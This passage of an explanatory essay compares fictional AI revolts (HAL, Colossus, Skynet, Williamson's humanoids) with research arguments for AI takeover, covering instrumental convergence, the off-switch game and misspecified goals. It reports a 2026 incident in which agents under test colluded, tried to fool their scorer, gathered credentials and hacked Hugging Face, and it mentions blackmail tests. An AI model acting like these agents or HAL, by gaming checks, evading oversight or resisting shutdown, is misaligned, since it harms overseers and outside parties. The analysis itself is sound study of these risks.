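These readings explain why the machines in the stories have a grievance and so often want freedom or revenge, but they fit the older legends less well. Čapek called his robots a modern form of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. In the common version that *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) retells, a rabbi in Prague has to deactivate his golem every Sabbath, and one week he forgets. The golem has no complaint against him. It becomes dangerous because he missed a safety step, so it is more like the enchanted broom in Wiener's fable than an oppressed worker.

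Other scholars begin with how the machine looks and moves. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that robots disturb people when they are too lifelike to pass for objects and not lifelike enough to seem alive, a range he called the uncanny valley. Brewminate's *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines* retells a story, probably untrue, in which the philosopher Descartes took a clockwork copy of his dead daughter to sea. The sailors opened its box, saw it sit up and threw it overboard. The Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020) tries to explain stories of robot rebellion by this kind of fear. It argues that people intuitively keep mind and matter apart, so a thinking object frightens them, and they then mistake their own fear for a threat from the object.

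That last step is the doubtful one. Goode describes videos in which staff of the robotics company Boston Dynamics push and kick their robots to test their balance. Viewers find the robots creepy, but the kicking also makes many of them uncomfortable, much as watching someone mistreat an animal would. The same confusion between living and lifeless things can lead to pity as well as fear. Colossus has no face and fills a mountain, and it frightens people because it has missiles.

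Religion offers two patterns. In one, the maker of artificial life tries to be like God and suffers for it. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* uses this pattern to explain the golem, a Jewish legend, but oddly relies on a prohibition that it attributes to Christianity. The other pattern is the apocalypse, in which the present world ends suddenly and a chosen few survive. This pattern fits film closely. Skynet's attack in the *Terminator* series is called "Judgment Day", and the last human city in *The Matrix* is called Zion. The pattern also fits the hopeful stories, which have the same sudden break but a happier ending. Goode considers the singularity as much prophecy as prediction, and he describes a television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku told a cheering audience that people who merged with machines would become "like the Gods". Religion accounts well for the suddenness and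 scale of these stories, but less well for why the end should come from a machine.

The last of these explanations is that people who fear AI are really afraid of themselves. Niels Wilde argued this in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through monster theory, an approach from literary studies that reads a culture's monsters as signs of what troubles it. On this reading, fear of a rogue AI often expresses fear of humanity's own power to destroy, and fear of depending on AI expresses discomfort with human weakness. The paper also traces fear of AI to social injustice, rapid change and doubts about what makes people human.

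With a list that long, the explanation can account for almost any fear of almost any invention, so it is hard to imagine evidence against it. It better answers the narrower question of why fictional machines have human vices. Ellison had only human hatred to draw on when he invented a computer that hates. HIIG's *The relevance of culture in the age of AI* gives the idea a political meaning, using the critic Roland Barthes's view that myths make people forget how things came to be made. Someone who sees AI as a demon may stop asking who built it and what for. This criticism applies to *2001*, which shows almost nothing of the people who built HAL, but not to *R.U.R.*, whose main characters run the factory.

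All four explanations concern where the fear comes from. A fear can come from religion or a guilty conscience and still be justified, so none of the explanations shows whether machines could take control.

### Is the pattern Western?

An opinion article in Asia Times presents anxiety about runaway AI as a Western preoccupation and attributes much of it to science fiction of the 1980s. But Reade and Čapek wrote stories about threatening machines long before then. Whether the anxiety is particularly Western is harder to judge.

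Tales of inventions that go wrong also appear outside the West. Palladium collects examples from several traditions, including books by the Egyptian god Thoth that drive their readers mad and a golden bride whom the Finnish smith Ilmarinen makes for himself. But these inventions don't rebel. The bride disappoints her maker because she is cold and lifeless. An ancient Chinese story in the *Liezi* comes closer to rebellion. A craftsman presents King Mu with an artificial man that sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines at the end of the performance. The furious king is ready to execute the craftsman, who saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The figure misbehaves much as a human might, but it never tries to rule anyone.

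Some modern Chinese stories about AI take a different form. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) studies two, one by Fei Dao and one by Xia Jia. In Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", the story of a lonely woman who lives with two robots alternates with scenes of Alan Turing talking to a machine he has built. The machines are company for unhappy people, and the suspense doesn't come from a revolt. Two stories cannot represent a national literature, just as *WALL-E* and *Her* could not show that Americans have no fear of AI.

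Western observers' own stereotypes can also distort comparisons of East and West. Noema argues that the Western fear of robots partly reflects Western stereotypes of the East as a place of bureaucratic control. A critic who contrasts a fearful West with a robot-loving East may be replacing one stereotype with another. The figures from Osawa and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their experts covered both Japanese and foreign works and the published categories don't separate the two.

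Japanese fiction contains both protective and threatening machines. Japanese writers have produced robot stories since the word "robot" arrived in 1924, according to Red Circle Authors' *The Uncanny Valley*, and a few did so earlier. The most famous Japanese robot is probably Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a child-sized hero who protects people. But in Tezuka's earlier comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being learns what it is and leads an army of enslaved robots against the human city. The revolt of artificial workers is a newer and narrower plot than the invention that goes wrong, and its best-known early version is European. Once that plot existed, Japanese artists could use it as readily as American ones.

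## How does the machine revolt of fiction compare with the argument for an AI takeover?

HAL, Colossus and Skynet, often listed together as evil computers, turn on people for different reasons. Many researchers who worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, argue that a machine could attempt one without hating anybody. HAL and Colossus roughly fit this argument. Skynet, whose name the press often uses as shorthand for dangerous AI, fits it least well.

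### What HAL, Colossus and Skynet want

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and has to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. It reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part and hear from Earth that an identical computer disagrees with HAL. HAL blames human error. The two men talk in private about disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. It refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back into the ship and tells him that the mission is too important for him to endanger.

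HAL seems to have two motives. It wants to complete the mission, which it can't do if the crew disconnect it. It may also dread disconnection itself, since it tells Bowman it is afraid while he is shutting it down. In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it has orders both to report truthfully and to keep a secret, but the film leaves the cause of its original mistake open.

In the film, Colossus does the job it was built to do. The United States gives the computer command of its nuclear missiles because a machine will not panic. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can reach it, which also means nobody can switch it off. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile, and one destroys a Soviet town before the governments give in. Engineers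 later try to disarm the missiles in secret, and Colossus detonates two of them in their silos. It then tells the world that it was built to prevent war and will now do so.

Skynet's motive gets only a few lines in the first *Terminator* film. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The sequel adds that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and it started a nuclear war to stop them.

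Amnon Eden, who ran a think tank on advanced computing, uses Skynet as his example of a malevolent superintelligence in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016). He contrasts it with HAL, the subtler and more rational machine of *2001*. Skynet does behave malevolently, since it hunts the survivors for decades, though in the sequel it first attacks to protect itself, much as HAL does. HAL has a mission to finish and Colossus has a war to prevent, but neither of the first two *Terminator* films gives Skynet a purpose that its survival would serve or explains what it would do once humans were gone.

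### Can a very intelligent machine have a terrible goal?

The researchers' argument begins by separating intelligence from goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently the "orthogonality thesis". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the thesis roughly as denying any intrinsic relationship between the two. A machine that is excellent at working out how to reach its goals will therefore not necessarily care about human welfare or dislike power. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

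A machine whose overriding goal is to make paperclips could know all about human morality and use the knowledge only to predict what people will do. Many people find this absurd. They say that a mind clever enough to take over the world would surely notice that paperclips are not worth it, and that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be better than we are at discovering them. According to *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom replies to critics by appealing to the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming, so that everything else the machine does serves them. Colossus is a fair illustration of such a machine, because it understands that people object to losing their freedom and tells them that they are losing only their pride.

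Bostrom's reply protects the thesis but makes it more modest. The thesis establishes at most that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Whether companies are likely to build such a machine depends on how they train it.

### Why would different goals lead to the same behaviour?

The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same means. If so, people could predict some of what a machine would do without knowing its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case for this claim in 2008, and Bostrom did so in 2012. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both do better if they stay in operation, keep their goals from being altered, and gain money, information and computing power. Tarsney groups most of these means together as forms of power. On this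 view, a machine with no survival instinct would still resist being switched off if that would keep it from finishing its task.

HAL and Colossus both reason this way, at least in part. Colossus's demand for a link to Guardian is an especially good example, because nobody told it to seek more knowledge or a partner. It seeks them because a joint machine can control both sides' missiles.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that the claim is much weaker than people assume. He points out that Bostrom's definition combines two claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will therefore pursue power. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. People commonly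 want a salary, but they rarely rob banks and almost never try to rule the world. A takeover requires the even stronger claim that machines would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021, which Thorstad examines at length. They model a machine that moves between states, each with a reward, and ask what it would do if someone shuffled the rewards among the states. In a much simplified case, the machine can end up in any of three states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is being switched off. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. A machine with randomly assigned rewards would therefore avoid being switched off two times out of three. It would do so more often if staying on let it reach more states.

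Thorstad replies that a machine acts on the values it has, and that its behaviour under shuffled values tells us little about it. He also imagines designers replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or a sensible machine would recognise that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it gives up the method of counting states on which the original result depends.

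Tarsney had already replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, using a more general model in which a machine faces a tree of decisions and chance events. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. But he also proves that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large fortune gives a machine more power than a large following for some goals and less for others.

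This difficulty shrinks as the amount of power a machine could gain grows. The power to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to a machine whatever its goals are. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of machines with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Colossus is in that position from the day its builders give it control of the missiles. HAL controls only one ship, and it kills to protect a mission without trying to rule anyone.

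Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that a machine has definite goals and chooses whatever best serves them, which may not be true of real systems. Tarsney himself doubts a common argument that any sufficiently optimised machine must work that way. He also notes that a language model is not very goal-directed by itself, but becomes more so when developers build it into an agent.

### The off-switch game

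Turing mentioned in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would let people do this. In their model, a robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

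Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to its plan being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to her.

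Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If the robot is also unsure whether its plan would turn out well or badly, it strictly prefers to wait for the human's decision, because that decision gives it information about the plan that it could not get any other way.

If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, the robot gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 from the good plans she allows and loses 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 on the bad plans she fails to stop. Waiting is then worth 6.8, still better than 4. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

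A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gets 10 by acting but only 9 by waiting, because the human will wrongly stop it one time in ten. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch, although its only goal is still what is best for her. In this example, acting becomes better than waiting once the robot is about 95% confident that the plan is good.

HAL is in much the same position. It trusts its own judgement, believes that people make mistakes, and regards the mission as too important to leave to them. Given those beliefs, locking Bowman out makes sense. But HAL had reported a fault in a sound antenna part, so the crew had good reason to want to disconnect HAL. HAL's overconfidence is more dangerous here than any dislike of the crew.

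Machines shouldn't always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can judge fairly well what it should do and the child can't, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But HAL follows the same reasoning as the car, and a machine that wrongly considers itself reliable can't discover its mistake by checking how confident it is.

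Later work supports the role of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates her preferences to a robot, which must then estimate them. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty may not be enough. In the numerical example, a robot facing a human who is wrong 40% of the time gets 3.2 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it will bypass her despite its uncertainty.

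The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would learn nothing useful from her decision to switch it off, because the decision is not evidence about paperclips. The game therefore suggests a way to control a well-meaning machine, but not a way to make one. The failure in Colossus is simpler, because the builders themselves removed the off switch before they had found out how the machine would interpret its orders.

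### How could training produce a goal that nobody intended?

The third step in the argument is that training may produce goals that a machine's designers did not choose. The argument needs this step because no engineer would deliberately put a machine in charge of the world's paperclip supply and give it no other goal. Thorstad describes two ways in which training produces unchosen goals, although he doubts that either leads to catastrophe.

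Designers can reward the wrong thing, because they can't write down everything they care about and choose something easier to measure instead. In one simulated garden, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn a goal that works during training but fails elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as quickly as possible where they were abundant, then destroyed the forest where there were fewer.

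Colossus looks like the first kind of failure on a huge scale. Its makers asked for peace but did not say that people should remain free to govern themselves. HAL is harder to classify because its orders conflicted and the film never explains how it learned.

Thorstad replies that these examples come from very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best. It refused, saying it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He argues that a system trained on text about nearly every subject understands such instructions as a person would, so its mistakes should become smaller and rarer as it improves. He accepts that some systems will still have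 faulty goals, but says nobody has shown that these goals would be bad enough to threaten humanity.

This is a serious objection to the old picture of a literal-minded genie, and it weakens Russell's example considerably. But it relies on a model's answers to hypothetical questions. A person can give the right answer in an ethics exam and still cheat at work, and a model under pressure to finish a difficult task could also act differently from how it answers. It is also hard to find out what goals a system has, because researchers still have trouble interpreting the inner workings of large models and, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system with the goal of disempowering people would have good reason to hide it.

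Even someone who accepted all three steps would need further premises to conclude that a takeover is coming. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument Thorstad uses, also claims that powerful goal-directed systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He adds that badly aligned systems will be much easier to build than well-aligned ones but will still look attractive enough to use, that some of them will seek power, and that they will gain enough of it to disempower all of humanity. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Tarsney, who defends one part of the case, says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole because it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

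### How closely do the stories match?

The clearest difference is consciousness. Skynet revolts when it becomes self-aware, but the researchers' argument doesn't depend on awareness. A machine has to choose actions that serve a goal, and a chess program can do that without feeling anything. In *2001*, Bowman tells a television interviewer that HAL acts as if it had emotions and that nobody can say whether they are real. HAL's reasoning would lead to the killings either way. Colossus has no awakening like Skynet's and becomes dangerous by pursuing the purpose it started with.

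Malice also matters much less in the research than in the films. According to Eden, almost all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference. A machine might harm people because they are in its way or because it could use the resources they live on. Even in the films, HAL is polite to Bowman while leaving him to die, and Colossus kills people to make others obey without any sign of enjoying it. Indifference would be no easier on the victims. The computer in Ellison's story keeps five people alive to torture them because it hates them, but an indifferent machine might have no reason to keep anyone alive.

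The films also differ from much of the research on how long a takeover would take. Skynet makes its decision in a microsecond and then fights human soldiers for decades. Many researchers expect that an attempted takeover by a much more capable system would succeed or fail quickly, since such a system would have little reason to start a war it might lose. But the argument for an AI takeover doesn't depend on a particular speed. Eden notes that accounts of how superintelligence would arrive range from a few hours to decades.

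Robot bodies are almost irrelevant to the argument for an AI takeover. Software with internet access could break into computers, steal money and persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. A machine that already controlled every missile and factory probably wouldn't need the metal skeletons of *The Terminator*. HAL has no body apart from the ship, and it kills using a pod and the doors. Colossus is more realistic still, because people do most of its work, building its equipment and carrying out its executions under threat of attack.

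Humans fare very differently in the three stories. Bowman defeats HAL because he finds a manual way into the ship. In *The Terminator*, the human army has practically won by 2029, so Skynet sends a killer into the past. The people in *Colossus* lose, which is the outcome closest to what researchers fear. But the argument doesn't imply that the first machine to try will be capable enough to succeed. A weaker one might move too early and fail, as HAL does, and leave people with a warning.

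HAL and Colossus fit the argument better than Skynet because their goals come from people and their violence follows from those goals. The realism of the technology has little to do with it. A viewer who asked how to prevent the disaster would think about HAL's orders and confidence, or about Forbin's decision to make Colossus unstoppable, whereas *The Terminator* mainly gives the viewer an enemy to destroy.

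### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack had a real victim, unlike the staged tests of 2025 in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on OpenAI's premises with a colleague from another group, Redwood Research.

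OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness, and was told that other methods would not count. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 did so. They began to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face.

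METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer that would judge their work, so they could fool it. Investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main motive. Roughly 30 seemed mainly to want solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are uncertain because an AI model sorted the motives, METR did not have time to check the results in detail, and a small share of the agents in the attack ran on that same model.

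This looks more like instrumental convergence than a revolt. The agents had a narrow goal from their task, and 66 of the 100 showed an interest in gaining passwords, other credentials or shared computing resources without anyone having to give them a desire for power. There was no awakening, no sign of hatred and no robot army. The nearest fictional parallel is Colossus and Guardian, which join forces across a barrier that their makers meant to keep closed.

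The agents' doubts about the attack were a weak safeguard in this case. This bears directly on Thorstad's objection, published a month earlier, that systems with a good understanding of morality will be less likely to exploit badly specified goals. METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, but also that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and it carried on. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretences.

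Other findings fit the argument less well. HAL kills to keep running, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their own run, because the results might help the others. This is hard to explain by a simple drive for self-preservation, though it makes sense if the agents had come to treat the group's success as their goal. The agents also did not behave as one mind, since they quarrelled over shared equipment and had to invent a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation.

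The agents also showed little interest in people. METR found that they often planned how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly planned how to avoid being noticed by people. None of them tried to warn anybody. Unlike fictional rebels, who are usually preoccupied with their masters, these agents focused on a marking system. Many of them tried hard to defeat a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

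A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, without anyone having to fight their way into a control room. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Thorstad could answer that breaking into a company to pass a test is still very far from disempowering humanity. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

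## Can a machine that protects and serves people take away their freedom?

HAL and Colossus have to kill people to stay in charge, but the humanoids of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" take over whole planets, mostly by invitation from their victims. In the story as first printed in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), Underhill sells clumsy household androids and meets the humanoids as competitors. They offer every home a free trial. Their booklet shows a woman bending over a stove, then relaxing while a robot waits on her. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid tells him he needn't work, a customer wants her money back for the android she bought last week, and the bank refuses Underhill another loan. A humanoid asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service. It tells him he really has no choice, because human enterprise is no longer necessary.

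The humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". These duties conflict whenever somebody wants to do something risky. The directive sets no priority between them, but the humanoids put guarding first. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, and the directive makes no exception for small risks, so the humanoids obey only the orders that keep people out of all danger. When Underhill drives through a stop light, the humanoid that catches him says that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It has no interest in punishing him, and it expects the police to become unnecessary once every human being is "completely supervised".

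In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) points out that the directive makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws, which also rank protection above obedience. In a later appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, he argues that Williamson was looking at Asimov's helpful robot from a different angle, not reviving the old hostile one. The humanoids object even to novels because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

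Their inventor, an old man named Sledge, meant well. A war fought with his scientific discoveries had destroyed his home planet, so he built the machines to stop people from ever fighting such a war again. He designed them so that no human could interfere with them, including himself. When he tries to destroy their central brain, he learns that they already knew about his plan. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having built them. They tell Underhill that a brain tumour had given the old man delusions.

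Stoddard reads the humanoids as a socialist state, since they absorb all private property and run everything as a single enterprise. The story supports him, but the humanoids also advertise, give away free samples and drive a rival into bankruptcy, so a reader who distrusts monopolies could just as easily see it as a warning about them. Williamson himself traced the story's feeling to his first years, on a remote ranch in Mexico. In a 1991 interview he said his mother was so frightened of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib too long, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

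### Would a better measure of harm help?

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" notice when people are unhappy and treat it with brain surgery. Schlock Value, in the book blog review *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), complains that machines so clever and kind would realise that boredom is bad for people and give them something to do, and calls this the main hole in the plot. But a machine that counts unhappiness as a harm can either let a man go back to his workshop, where he might cut himself, or alter him so that he no longer misses it. Surgery is the safer option if changing what somebody wants doesn't count as a harm.

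Better measurement can solve only part of the problem. Suppose climbing is worth 10 to a woman and has an expected harm of 4, cooking is worth 3 and has an expected harm of 0.1, and sitting still is worth 0 and has no expected harm. A machine that only minimises harm makes her sit still. It rules out even cooking, because 0.1 is more than 0.

A more sensible machine subtracts each activity's harm from its value and forbids only activities that score below zero. Climbing scores 6, cooking 2.9 and sitting 0, so she may do all three. This meets the reviewer's complaint, because the machine now counts an activity's benefit to her as well as the harm it might do.

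Her neighbour also wants to climb, but the machine estimates that climbing is worth only 2 to him. His score is 2 − 4 = −2, so the machine stops him. If it has misjudged how much he enjoys climbing, better data will fix the mistake. But even if the estimate is correct, he can still say that he has the right to take a bad risk with his own safety.

The designers could add a bonus for choosing freely. A bonus of 3 would raise his score to 1 and let him climb, but on a steeper cliff with an expected harm of 6, his score would fall below zero again. The machine could still stop him, and someone else would have set the bonus. His objection is partly about who decides, so no set of weights can fully meet it. A rule that the machine may warn competent adults but never stop them would meet it. Some climbers would then die whom the machine could have saved. Most countries don't accept that trade-off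 everywhere. They make drivers wear seat belts, for example, though voters can repeal those laws.

*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, uses a similar example to argue against the early work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to study how to make a superintelligence safe. A robot is looking after a child who wants to climb a tree. It has to weigh the danger of a fall against the good that taking risks does for a growing child, and more computing power wouldn't settle how much each should count. The essay concludes that nobody could guarantee a robot's good behaviour without first settling ethics, which philosophers have failed to do for over two thousand years.

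A guarantee is a lot to ask, and parents don't ask it of human babysitters. They hire somebody sensible for an evening and can dismiss her if she does the job badly. The robot babysitter would also get its authority from the parents, over a child who can't yet judge such risks but will later be able to. Underhill, by contrast, is a competent adult who never hired the humanoids and can't dismiss them.

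According to *The New Atlantis*, Yudkowsky disliked Asimov's approach because it treats robots as unwilling subjects who need laws to restrain them. He wanted to build machines that were friendly of their own will. Williamson's story suggests that this might not be enough, because the humanoids never look for loopholes in the Prime Directive and seem entirely devoted to the people they imprison.

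### Consent and the way back

Asimov took a much kinder view of benevolent control. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four regions of the Earth rely on Machines, vast computers that follow the Three Laws, to plan their economies. The World Coordinator investigates a series of small errors in the plans. As Stoddard explains, each error takes money and influence from executives who want to make their own decisions. The Machines make these errors on purpose because they have concluded that humanity is better off under their guidance, and they quietly weaken anyone who threatens it. Executives can ignore the Machines' instructions, but the Machines expect this and allow for it in the next plan, so the disobedience has no effect.

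Nobody voted to give the Machines this control, and hardly anybody knows they have it. When the Coordinator protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand. She has a point, since few people have ever chosen the economy they live in. But people can study economic and social forces and sometimes change them, as governments try to do in a recession, whereas the Machines in the story foresee attempts to resist them and arrange for those attempts to fail.

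In the film *I, Robot* (2004), similar reasoning leads to a robot revolt. VIKI, a computer that controls the latest household robots, decides that people's wars and pollution make them unfit to look after themselves. It has the robots confine people to their homes and use force against anyone who resists. People fight back, and a detective named Spooner destroys VIKI.

Spooner dislikes robots because of a rescue years earlier, when one found him and a young girl in two sinking cars. He ordered it to save the girl, but it calculated that he had a 45% chance of surviving and she had an 11% chance, so it saved him. The robot chose correctly if its task was to maximize the chance that somebody lived. But Spooner was willing to give up his own chance for hers, and the robot treated his wish as irrelevant.

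Nobody in particular makes the decisions in Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909). The worldwide Machine has a human Central Committee, but the Committee mostly announces changes that come from a general pressure nobody can trace. People can't even choose the size of their beds, because offering another size would mean altering the whole Machine. They need the Committee's permission to visit the surface or become parents. The Committee has people who break the rules put outside, and nearly everyone believes the air there is fatal. When the Committee abolishes the respirators needed for surface visits, most people accept this calmly because they have already stopped wanting to go.

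It is hard to say whether the Machine's users consent. Rebels once rose against the Machine, and their bones still lie around the exits as a warning. Officials kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, on the grounds that athletes would be unhappy in small rooms. Public nurseries raise the rest. The users are content partly because the system has selected and raised people who would be. A test of autonomy based on how people came by their wishes would count this against the Machine, even if all its users sincerely praised it.

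The people in Forster's story also can't take control back, because each person knows only his or her own duties and nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to one committee, which promises to forward her complaint to another. After a while she stops noticing the fault. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, and nobody remembers how to replace it. The humanoids have to guard their brain against Sledge, but the Machine doesn't need guarding because people couldn't run it themselves.

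The passengers of *WALL-E* (2008) are nearly as helpless. Their ancestors boarded the spaceship *Axiom* for a five-year cruise while robots cleaned up an Earth buried in rubbish. Seven hundred years later, their descendants spend the day in floating chairs with screens in front of their faces, and most can barely stand. The autopilot won't take them home because a long-dead company executive secretly ordered it never to return. It obeys the wrong person, and the passengers can't object to an order they have never heard of. Once the captain finds out, he only has to reach a manual switch, which nobody has removed.

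### Objectives that leave something out

AI researchers would call the Prime Directive a misspecified objective, because it leaves out something its maker cared about. Stuart Russell has explained that if a machine's objective covers only some of the things people value, the machine will often push the others to an extreme, because it loses nothing by doing so. The humanoids count harm but not choice. Each freedom they remove lowers the risk of an accident a little, so they have no reason to stop while any freedom remains. Wiener made a similar point with his tales of wishes granted too literally.

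Nobody can list everything that people value, so Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that designers instead build machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Early in Williamson's story, Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails. Russell's machine would take this as evidence that he enjoys using tools, and it would hesitate before locking them away.

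As in the off-switch game, uncertainty gives the machine a reason to leave the decision to the person affected. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that climbing is worth 10 to the neighbour and an 80% chance that it is worth 2. The average value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is less than the expected harm of 4. If the machine had to decide for him, it would forbid the climb and score 0. If it leaves the decision to him and he knows what climbing is worth to him, he will climb only if it is worth 10, for an expected result of 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2, which is better than 0.

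This is a large improvement on the humanoids, but the machine defers to him only because he knows something it doesn't. Once it was sure that climbing was worth 2 to him, it would gain nothing by asking. Russell can reply that many people want to make their own choices, and that a machine which satisfied their preferences would respect that preference too. The reply works as long as people still want to choose for themselves, but Vashti doesn't, and neither does Sledge after his operation.

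A machine could also make its task easier by changing what people want, a problem Russell acknowledges. The humanoids can operate on people's brains, so people's approval of their rule is poor evidence that it is good. This complicates how readers judge them. Stoddard notes that Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), seems to end in their favour, and he leaves open whether Williamson was serious or grimly ironic. Kirkus Reviews' review finds the sequel more hopeful.

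Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Vashti has lived in one room and learned about the world from lectures. If she knew more, as the proposal imagines, she might want to see the hills that her son Kuno risks his life to visit.

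But paternalists have long told people that they would agree if they understood. Underhill refuses to sign away his business, and the machine might decide that a wiser Underhill would have signed. He couldn't check this, because the wiser Underhill exists only in the machine's calculations. Humanity's extrapolated wish might well be to run its own affairs without help, and in that case the machine would stand back. Even then, people would be free because a machine had calculated that they would want to be, and they would have to trust its calculations.

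### Losing control without a takeover

Russell and Yudkowsky both ask what a machine should aim at. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that good answers wouldn't be enough, because people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its developers intended. Kulveit and colleagues say that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. They think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

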